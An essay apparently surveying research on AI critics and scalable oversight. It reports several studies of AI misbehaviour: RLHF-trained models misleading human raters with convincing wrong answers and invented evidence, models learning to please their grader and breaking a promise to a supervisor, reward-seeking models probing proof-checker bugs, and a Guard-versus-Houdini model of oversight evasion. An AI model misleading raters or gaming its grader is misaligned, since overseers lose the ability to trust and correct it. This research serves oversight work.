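Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques", but gave reasons for caution. The raters who supplied the ground truth for summaries miss flaws themselves, perhaps systematically. A model can also score a flawed summary correctly without noticing the flaw, for example if it recognises a rater's writing style and has learned that this rater's summaries tend to be poor. Some of the gap between flaw scores and critiques may therefore be statistical guesswork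 that no critique could express. Most people can likewise tell a cat from a dog in a photo but would struggle to prove it in words.

If the flaw score is the better detector, a developer could skip the critiques and train on the score directly. But the score comes from raters' labels, so if those labels miss a type of flaw, the score may favour misleading answers without giving anyone a reason to check them. Saunders and colleagues also describe a case where a critic could do better than any score. If nobody knows about a common security hole, no rater will have labelled code as having it, but a critic might still describe it in a way that a person can confirm.

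### Later evidence on unstated errors

Many later tests of critics do not separate detecting a flaw from stating it. *RealCritic* (2025) points out that an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, counted a critique as good if its verdict on the solution was correct, so a critic could pass by rejecting a wrong solution for a false reason. The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 gap comes from Kong and colleagues, who compared right verdicts with right reasons on university proofs. Their comparison covers one subject and doesn't show how the gap changes with scale.

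*DeepCritic* (2025) reports that models checking maths solutions step by step often wrote brief, superficial critiques that echoed the reasoning they were supposed to judge. More deliberate training can help. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the critic missed an error after imitation training, detected it after the first stage of reinforcement learning, and added a useful correction only after the second.

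*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into reasoning that models had written and let the models continue. The models sometimes reached the right final answer without ever mentioning the mistake. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied these unspoken recoveries, and strengthening or weakening it changed how well the models dealt with errors. A developer might one day use such a signal to prompt a critic to look again. But the experiment concerns errors in a model's own reasoning, and a model that gets past a mistake may have solved the problem afresh without recognising that anything was wrong.

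### Critics that share the writer's mistakes

No method of drawing out a critic's knowledge helps with a flaw that the critic doesn't detect, and a critic from the same network as the writer is likely to have the same gaps in knowledge. Using another company's model as the critic helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing measure, error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would show by chance:

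k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose a writer and a critic each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions, and both are wrong on 4%. If they instead agree on 84%, then k = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 12%. The critic is still 80% accurate, but it gets wrong 60% of the questions the writer gets wrong, instead of 20%.

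Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. For oversight this matters, because a critic that has a different wrong answer in mind will at least object, and the objection may lead the rater to look more closely. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that two models give to option o, their observed agreement on a question is

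Σₒ p₁(o) × p₂(o),

averaged over all questions. The correction for chance has the same form as before.

Nine models judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models judged a small Qwen2.5 model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects differences in the models' accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and tended to be lower for the larger judges.

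Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the correction for chance. If this continues, developers will find it harder to get a strong critic with different blind spots just when people rely on critics most.

This evidence is correlational, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests because researchers lack a good way to measure overlap between mistakes in free text. The judges gave verdicts without having to point out flaws. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the trend may have changed since.

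Shared mistakes also weaken plans to add more AI checkers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that raters may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, and suggests using further AI help to criticise the critique. A second critic can expose a false objection, but if it shares the first one's blind spots, it is unlikely to raise a valid objection that the first one missed. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the AI reviewers together caught more errors than any one of them did, but there were still a few that none of them caught.

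### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The flaws discussed so far are ordinary mistakes that critics happen to miss. RLHF can also make mistakes harder to catch, because it rewards whatever raters approve of.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write programs for competition-style problems. Both tasks have known answers, but the researchers kept those out of the reward:

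- For the passages, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbots.
- For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot, people had usually checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so this imitated a human reviewer.

The second reward agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as two raters agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. The correlation between raters' verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

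The researchers then recruited 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, and ten students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
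|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval did not come from more correct answers. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not simply become careless.

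The trained models' arguments were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely more on running tests, but the programs often passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The student missed the errors in the trained model's program, even though the original model's program failed the student's first test.

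Wen and colleagues did not give the raters a critic, so their experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped. They noted that Saunders and colleagues had tested critiques on deliberately misleading answers but that most other work on AI assistance had not done so.

### A dispute over how natural the result was

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in this experiment's code when they set out to build on it, and they describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the reward models for the passage task received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model writing the answers received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, and the passages average about 5,000 tokens. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to determine the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases.

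Under these conditions, a model can rarely learn to give correct answers, and the reward model cannot distinguish them from incorrect ones, so training mainly rewards persuasive writing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The shortened passages therefore cannot fully explain that pattern.

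The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters cannot check long documents either. But their paper does not mention the shortened passages and presents the training as standard practice. The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces effects this large. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

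Some of the evidence still holds after their re-analysis. They reran only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human tests, in which raters approved more wrong answers even though they had the passages. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but most problems were intact.

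A reward model that hasn't seen the passage also resembles a rater who lacks the knowledge to check an answer, a problem assisted evaluation is supposed to fix. But a highly capable model would often have the knowledge to answer correctly even when its rater didn't, while Wen and colleagues' model usually had no way to work out the right answer. Whether a model with that knowledge would learn to give correct answers or merely persuasive ones probably depends on how often raters reward each.

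### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model trained this way may become more persuasive without representing the rater at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the more general possibility that training might teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, even when it conflicts with what users or developers want. They call this reward-seeking.

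A model trying to please its grader is hard to detect, because it behaves just like one trying to do the task properly whenever the grader rewards proper work. Telling the model that the grader's preference differs from the user's doesn't reliably distinguish the two. In some cases, models recognised such a statement as a test and chose the user's preference because they expected to be graded on it.

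The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and the company's leaders prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. If both copies follow the grader, their behaviour differs in a predictable direction. Let R₁ be how often the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers, and R₂ how often the second copy uses that same style, which its grader dislikes. The measure is

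gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)),

and a positive gap means that the grader has more influence than the leaders.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, whether it was set against the company's leaders, users or a fictional European law. The balance between those other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on longer exercises.

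The most striking results came from testing honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each condition, the company's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, which tempted models to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

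Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. The training that taught them to cheat raised the grader's average influence on one choice of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The trend comes from a single training run, most tasks were short, and training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also partly failed on a model they had trained to please users, indicating on three of four tests that this model leaned slightly towards the grader. Since the o3 models had received no safety training, the results don't show how a released model would behave.

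The grader in these documents was a program rather than a person assisted by a critic. If the tendency carries over to human ratings, a better critic would still help by bringing what the grader rewards closer to what the developer wants. But the model would still pursue reward wherever the two differ. It would have no incentive to be honest about flaws that both the critic and the rater miss, and its good behaviour on the flaws they catch would make it look trustworthy.

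### The step from better ratings to a better model

Neither of OpenAI's critic experiments trained a model on ratings people made with a critic's help. McAleese and colleagues wrote that an ideal test would compare models trained with and without such ratings. This was too expensive, so they assumed that if raters catch more bugs, training on their ratings will produce a better model. But they also warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases, which is one reason the model might not be better.

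The formula that links preferences to reward shows how such a bias could do harm. If raters prefer A to B with probability P, the reward model learns a score difference of ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose unaided raters prefer secure code to insecure code in 60% of pairs, a difference of 0.41, and a critic raises this to 75%, or 1.10. The critic also wrongly objects to a good library, and raters believe it, so they prefer code without the library in 80% of pairs, a difference of 1.39. If the effects are additive, secure code that uses the library scores 0.29 lower than insecure code that doesn't (1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29). Without the critic, it would score 0.41 higher. If few programs use the library, raters could still be more accurate on average with the critic, but the reward would be wrong wherever the library appears.

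A critic can repeat the same mistake to every rater. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" for this reason, but it is referring to AI judges that replace people. Human raters who reject a critic's false claims would remove some of the bias, though they would remove less of it the more they defer to the critic.

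Even if the critic makes no false claims, a model may learn to make errors that assisted raters miss. The bugs in OpenAI's tests came from people or from a model trained on ordinary ratings, so no model had yet had the chance to learn what gets past an assisted rater. For example, assisted raters might catch 80 of the 100 flawed answers in a set of 1,000. If training removes 75 of those 80 flaws but none of the 20 that raters miss, only 25 answers are still flawed, and raters catch 5 of them. The model is much better, but the critic's measured success rate has fallen from 80% to 20%. If training also rewards flawed answers that look convincing, the number that raters miss could rise from 20 to 60 or 100, and the raters' own figures would not show the increase.

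Saunders and colleagues had an easy way to look for early signs of this problem. They used critiques to pick the best of several answers, which is a mild form of training on the critiques. If the critiques are a sound guide, picking from more answers should give better results. On summaries, the best of four was better than the best of two, but the best of eight was possibly worse than the best of four. The data were noisy, but the researchers took them as a sign that their critics were not robust judges of quality.

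### Training critics on answers meant to fool them

Developers could train the critic on such answers too, since tampering and the sneaky prover already supply convincing errors. But both methods depend on knowing that an answer is flawed, so an error that nobody has recognised cannot enter the critic's training data as an error.

Defences that work on planted flaws may also fail on flaws that arise in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had trained to write it. On programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to deceive, the detector was little better than guessing. A critic might do better because it examines the code itself, and the dispute over Wen and colleagues' training method applies here too.

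### Partial tests of the missing step

Some experiments test parts of the assumption that better judgements produce better models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues' repair of the passage task also gives some support to the assumption, since a reward model that could read the passage helped to produce a model that answered correctly. The reward model's effect is hard to isolate, though, because the model writing the answers received the full passage at the same time.

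In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. With correct labels, it reached 86.3%. A model can therefore become more accurate than its supervisor, and better labels help further. The gains were larger where the two models made different mistakes, which is another reason to worry if capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

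DeepSeek's work on proofs comes closer to the full process, because DeepSeek trained a proof-writing model on a critic's judgements and experts then confirmed some of the resulting proofs. But no rater used the critic's comments to reach a judgement, so the work tests a critic that replaces people during most of the training.

The comparison that McAleese and colleagues described would need two copies of a model, trained on the same requests by similar raters, who would have a critic's help with only one copy. Researchers would then need to count flaws in both copies' answers using a measure that neither the raters nor the critic could influence, such as hidden tests for code. A single round might make the critic look better than it is, because the first answers it reviewed would come from a model that had never trained against it. A second round, using the trained model's answers, would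 show whether the critic could still find the remaining flaws.

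## Whether the gains carry over to work beyond human ability

Hidden tests can show whether a trained model has improved only if someone knows what a right answer looks like. OpenAI's three demonstrations had the same requirement, so they all relied on flaws or answers people already knew.

Researchers can show that help makes judgement more accurate only if they know which judgements are right. Without that knowledge they can still measure how often raters agree, but agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. If raters all start to follow the same unreliable critic, for instance, they may agree on nearly everything and be right less often.

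The claim that AI can help people judge superhuman output is therefore an inference from tasks that people could already judge. It needs three premises:

- A critique remains easier to judge than the work it criticises, even when the judge could not have done the work.
- Critics improve at least as fast as the systems they check.
- Developers can train critics, and people can tell how far to trust them, without ground truth.

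Legibility training needs the same premises, with an easily checked solution in place of the critique.

### Testing people who know less than the model

In 2021, alignment researchers proposed a test design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more about a task than one group of people and less than another. The first group does the task with the model's help. The second takes no part until the scoring, when it supplies the right answers.

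For example, a model might answer questions about a scientific paper that it has read in full, while the raters who judge its answers have read only the abstract. People who have read the whole paper then score the raters' judgements. If unaided raters score U, assisted raters A and the experts E, the help has closed this share of the gap:

(A − U) / (E − U).

Recchia and colleagues' experiment on law, medicine and Lojban used roughly this design, with an answer key in place of the experts. By this measure, the model's help closed (71 − 55) / (100 − 55), or about 36%, of the gap. Accepting every answer from the model would have closed 44%.

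Sandwiching is a harder test than the one OpenAI set its raters, because the people in the lower group lack something they need. But it works only where experts exist, so a person could always close the gap with more study or time. Raters who have read only an abstract are missing the rest of the text, and help that makes up for that might not be enough when what's missing is an idea nobody has had before.

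The model has an advantage in these tests, too. It has learned from experts' writing, so it can explain a diagnosis in words that doctors have refined over generations of teaching. It would have no such text to learn from for a result that no person has ever explained.

Researchers can also tune a method until the experts' scores look good and then report the version that worked. With superhuman work, they would have to choose a version without those scores.

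### The dispute over checking and doing

The premise that critiques stay easy to judge is a special case of Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepted that the principle has exceptions, such as encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but breaking the encryption is much harder. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures do fit the principle, since they are very hard to forge and easy for everyone to verify. Leike thinks an exception matters only if it covers something people need to evaluate, and that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

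Sceptics reply that much of the principle's appeal comes from an unrepresentative set of problems, those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing a solution. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program will stop.

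Defenders of the principle answer that nobody has to evaluate every possible program. A customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for another. This is a good answer when there are plenty of acceptable alternatives, but otherwise a customer who rejects everything that is hard to check may also reject the best solutions. The legibility tax in OpenAI's maths experiment was a small example of this.

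Security offers a practical example of the sceptics' point. Suppose a company hires a contractor to write a large block of code for an app. The contractor can use only patterns they understand well, but the company's reviewer has to deal with whatever patterns the contractor chose. Formal verification can prove that the code meets a specification, but the company first has to write down exactly what it wants, which may be as much work as writing the code.

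People also risk getting only the qualities they can check. A buyer can see a chair's colour in the shop but may need months to find out whether it hurts their back. If buyers choose by what they can see, manufacturers will improve the colour. Likewise, people could safely hand over to AI the parts of AI research that are easy to verify and still have no help with the parts that matter most.

Most of this disagreement is about which kind of work is being judged. In mathematics, recognising a good proof is far easier than finding one. When the value of the work depends on a series of judgement calls, a reviewer may have to repeat most of the thinking. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Being able to test the work also helps a reviewer judge it. For example, a programmer who can run the code has much more evidence than one who can only read it.

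A tendency that holds on average is weaker support than it looks. Researchers who submit papers to a conference mostly do not search for errors that the referees will miss, but training a model on the referees' approval would amount to such a search, and so would push the model's work towards exceptions to the tendency.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* sets the modest target of aligning a system that can make more progress on alignment than people can. Even that target would require people to evaluate work beyond their own ability. The essay *can we safely automate alignment research* examines research at or above the level of top human experts, and it starts with evaluation problems that could arise even if the AI were not working against anyone. One reason to automate alignment research is that human researchers are slow and scarce, but those same researchers would have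 to check the AI's work.

### Arguments with no step that is easy to fault

A critic model can correctly classify a conclusion as false and still be unable to show what is wrong with the argument for it. Researchers found this problem while studying debate and call it the obfuscated-arguments problem.

In a recursive debate, debater A supports a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. Debater B picks one to dispute, A breaks that one down further, and they continue until the judge can check what remains. If A's original claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims must be false, and B wins by disputing a false one at each step. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that A may be able to choose a breakdown in which only one of the smaller claims is false and neither debater has enough computing power to find it.

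The standard example concerns prime numbers. Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two large primes, and A claims that x is prime. B knows the claim is wrong, because fast tests can show that x is not prime without revealing its factors. A defends the claim by dividing the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and asserting that each range contains no factor. Nine of these assertions are true. B would have to factor x to find the false one, and no published method can do that for a number of this size.

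If B guesses, the chance of picking the false assertion is one in ten. If A then splits the range B picked into ten and B guesses again, the chance that B guesses correctly for five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. In nearly every debate, B therefore disputes something true and loses. A judge watching can't tell this from a debate in which A argues honestly and B raises a bad objection.

In this example B has another way to win, because the judge could run the primality test. The problem is more serious when the judge cannot check the only evidence against a conclusion. A critic model's flaw score can be evidence of that kind.

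The work also proposes a remedy, prover-estimator debate, in which B estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. A gains only by showing that an estimate is wrong, which A cannot do without knowing more than B about where the flaw is. B's estimates only have to be good enough that A, with limited computing power, can't distinguish them from the truth. For the ten ranges, B knows that one of the ten assertions is false but not which one, so it can give each a probability of 90%.

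Errors in the estimates could still add up. In the researchers' simplified example, a claim is divided into q parts, and hiding a flaw one level further down shifts B's probability by at most 1/q². The errors across all q parts then total at most 1/q.

The honest side still needs an argument that can survive small errors. The claim that x is prime fits this requirement poorly, because it depends on all ten assertions, and raising each estimate from 90% to 100% would reverse the verdict. A scientific conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence fits better. The result is theoretical and assumes idealised debaters, so it cannot show how often real arguments are robust enough, or whether people could judge the estimates.

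### What happens as the gap grows

Most experiments with assistance compare help with no help at one level of ability. Forecasting how well people can oversee superhuman systems also requires knowing how the results change as the gap in ability between system and overseer grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a contest between a Guard, the model that oversees, and a Houdini, the stronger model that tries to get past it. The outcome is a probability, which makes the success of oversight a matter of degree.

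Each model has an Elo score for general ability and another for skill at a particular oversight game. As general ability increases, skill at the game stays flat while models are too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off. The line can have a different slope for the Guard, which oversees, than for the Houdini, which is overseen, and comparing the two slopes gives a measure of whether critics keep pace. If the Houdini's line is steeper, each new generation of models is harder to oversee than the last, even for an overseer of the same generation.

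Engels and colleagues used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model helps align a stronger one, which then helps align one stronger still. The scheme resembles OpenAI's plan for assistants that train better assistants. If Δ is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, n equal steps reduce the gap at each step to Δ/n, which makes each step easier. But every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

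Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that game skill rises point for point with general ability for both roles. Suppose also that overseeing is the easier role, so that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. With the usual Elo formula, the chance of winning every step is

[1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − 400)/400))]ⁿ.

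| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 88% | 37% |

Two steps work best here, but they still fail more than 40% of the time. Without the Guard's advantage, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. So nesting helps only when overseeing is already easier than escaping, which is the same premise as the one about easy critiques. How quickly each side improves at the game as its general ability grows matters just as much. If a Guard gains half a point in the game for every point of general ability while a Houdini gains a full point, the Guard's 400-point advantage is gone once both have gained 800 points of general ability.

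The model optimistically assumes that a Guard that wins its game produces a next Guard that people can trust. Its overseers are also AIs. People take part only at the start, when they decide to trust the first Guard, and their ability stays the same.

Another way to cope with a growing gap is to have people judge something further removed from the work itself. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* extends Leike's principle with the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than writing the critique. If so, people might be able to judge a critique of a critique when they can't judge the original answer. The researchers tested up to three levels of critique, first with people in every role, then with people judging AI models' chains of critiques on tasks where AI outperforms the average person, and finally with AI models alone.

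They conclude that the hypothesis holds. But the gains when people judged AI output were modest, and exceeding the average person's ability is a weak test, since experts already knew the answers to the tasks. As a chain gets longer, the judge also sees more arguments about other arguments, and may become good at deciding which side argued better without becoming better at telling whether the original answer is right.

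### What a proof checker settles

By 2026, AI systems had produced mathematics that people had failed to produce for decades. In May, an internal model at OpenAI disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, related to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Mathematicians verified the proof in a companion paper, according to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), and one of them called the problem "arguably the best known" in the field. Experts could judge this superhuman work much as they would a colleague's.

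Two results from October needed more than that. One was OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version runs to 1,147 pages. The proof also came in Lean, a language in which people or models write proofs as code. A small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results.

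This kind of checking prevents obfuscation because a computer inspects every step, so a prover can't hide one false step among a million. It also provides something close to ground truth without anyone needing to know the answer beforehand or understand the proof.

But the checker establishes only that the proof supports the theorem as written in code. Suppose someone announces a proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but the theorem in the code has "two odd numbers" instead of "two primes". The computer will accept a correct proof of this trivial statement, and the announcement will still be wrong. Most readers could spot the difference in this example, but spotting a similar error in a theory of quantum physics takes specialists.

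OpenAI took its proof to a panel of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross. In early November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) described the panel's task as checking that the definitions and statements in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the code agreed with the written proof. The panel had finished with the first submission by 25 November. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, so the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced.

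The committee's check found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. No proof checker would have found either problem, because the first concerns what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory" and the second concerns the history of the subject.

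An AI critic might have caught the weak theorem, and people could then have confirmed the flaw by comparing two definitions. Still, expert time was the bottleneck, even with a computer doing nearly all of the checking. Five leading specialists took several weeks to deal with the statement of one theorem and its sources. They kept the material private while they worked, which annoyed mathematicians who wanted to examine it themselves. The Lean proof went online on 10 November with part of the material still missing, as Lausson (2026) recounts in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. Two weeks later the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed.

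### What experts and AI added to the 3SUM result

The other October result concerns two textbook problems. In 3SUM, a computer must decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it must find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively, and many computer scientists had assumed that no method could be substantially faster. They had used that assumption to build a theory of which other problems are hard.

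Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted it with methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. The saving for 3SUM is a factor of n^0.0008, which reaches 2 only when n is 2^1250, a number with 377 digits, so people can confirm the improvement only through a proof, not by timing a program.

Anthropic's Claude found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens in the session without any human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay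 them.

The two were unusually well placed to judge it because they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. They kept the core of the algorithm but presented it differently and changed its numerical settings. The material they received also connected the algorithm to one of the standard problems in a new way. They replaced this with already published connections, which made the proof easier for colleagues to follow and showed how the result fits into existing theory. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute three further conjectures for part of the range those conjectures cover.

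After Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main theorems in Lean, along with every earlier result they depend on. The Lean version does not cover the methods for real-valued inputs, the faster method for unweighted networks, or the refutation of the three further conjectures, so readers rely on the authors' proofs for those parts, as usual.

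So people understood this proof before a computer checked it, whereas with Yang–Mills the computer check came first. The order affects how strong the experts' confidence is as evidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams became confident by working through the argument, which shows that people can sometimes judge a superhuman discovery. They also used Claude throughout to help with writing, figures and checking mathematical details. This was an everyday use of assisted evaluation, but nobody compared it with how the same experts would have done alone.

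AI also helped to make the argument simpler. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, used a large group of AI agents to look for other proof strategies and then refined the result with ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Their proof gives weaker exponents, which amounts to a small legibility tax. In return, readers can check its central identity by hand. To compute p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then for any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃,

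Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂,

where the sum runs over j = 1, 2, 3. Each bracket expands to (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ. Added up, the first terms equal the product that the formula subtracts, the second terms vanish because the three q's sum to zero, and the third terms are the answer.

The identity uses seven multiplications to do the work of two, but it saves multiplications overall because many answers can share the six products from the brackets. Only the seventh product belongs to a single answer. In one step of the method, with a setting k, a pool of 6^k shared products serves k × 6^(k−1) answers, or 6/k shared products per answer. At k = 81, the smallest value the proof allows, that is about 0.07. The method then applies the same trick to the remaining, smaller multiplications.

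The identity goes back to work that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, so experts had the main ingredient for more than forty years without finding this use for it. A patient reader can verify the identity in a few minutes, which makes this an unusually clear case of checking being easier than discovery. The case is also favourable to checking, because the problems can be stated in one sentence and every step of the solution is either valid or not.

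### How far experts can lean on the checker

Formal checks have begun to change what experts do before they believe a result. In 2016, Yuen proved a weaker version of a statement but left the statement itself open. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is Yuen's response to an OpenAI proof of that statement. Yuen had not yet had time to look closely at the write-up but presumed the proof was correct, and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version. An expert who reasons this way relies on the Lean checker and on whoever wrote the formal statement.

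That trust has limits. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, reports that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is under 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code, but it includes only errors found so far.

Lean code carries an important signal, according to Xena, but readers need to run some tests on AI-written code before they rely on it. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through, and a model trained for reward may look for such faults. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had run these tests systematically by mid-November.

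Proof checkers could also take the place of the experts that sandwiching lacks. Researchers could collect written proofs by AI systems, some of them faulty, and ask mathematicians to judge them with or without a critic's help. Lean's verdicts would serve as the answer key, provided someone had confirmed that the formal statements matched the written ones. This would measure how well people judge, with a critic's help, work that no person had managed to produce. It would cover only the correctness of mathematical proofs.

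### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the questions behind two human-written papers on AI, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. They then asked original authors to review what the agents wrote and score it from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"), as reviewers at AI conferences do.

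The personas paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The people the researchers surveyed had given a median estimate of a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, so the rejections were not very surprising. Both reviewers complained that the data and experiments were poorly motivated, the work contributed nothing new, and the prose was very hard to read.

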